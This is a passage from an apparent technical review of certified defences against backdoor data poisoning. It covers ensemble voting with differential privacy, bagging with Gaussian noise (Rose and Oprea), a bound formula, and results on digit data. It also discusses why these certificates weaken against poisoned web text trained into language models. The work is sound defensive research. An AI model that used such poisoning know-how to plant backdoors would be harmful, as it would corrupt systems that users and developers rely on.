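Two papers from 2026 combine the two approaches in one certificate. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats a vote among k models as if one model, drawn at random, gave the answer. If m documents are poisoned, the drawn model is affected with probability at most m/k, which is 49.9% for 250 documents and 501 models. Combining this probability with the limit for any noise added to the input gives a certificate that covers an attacker who changes both the training data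 and the test image. The paper also derives tighter certificates for private training and corrects an earlier analysis that underestimated how much a larger group of poisoned examples can change a gradient. Its experiments use only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a random sample and add noise to every example in it. Their attacker can alter m of the n training examples, each by at most a set distance r. If a model's sample has K examples, the number s of altered ones among them follows a binomial distribution. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of any outcome can change by at most

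Σ P(s) · [ 2Φ( r√s / (2σ) ) − 1 ],

where the sum runs over s from 0 to K and Φ is the normal distribution function. Sampling keeps s small, and noise reduces the effect of the altered examples that remain. The full certificate uses a whole family of such limits and can also allow for a trigger in the test image.

On a task with only two handwritten digits, combining bagging with noise certified the correct answer for over 45% of test images when 2% of the training images were poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling certified no test images when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. The advantage depends on the attacker making only small changes. On the full digit data, raising the permitted distance from 1 to 2 reduced the certificate nearly to what bagging alone provides.

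That is a serious limitation for text, because someone who publishes a web page chooses every word of it, so the poison isn't limited to a small distance r. As r grows, the term in brackets approaches 1 whenever a sample contains any poison, and only the protection from sampling remains. If each model reads a random 1/501 of the 156 million documents, it has about a 39% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned ones. Estimating the vote shares accurately enough for the certificate also requires a great many models. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.
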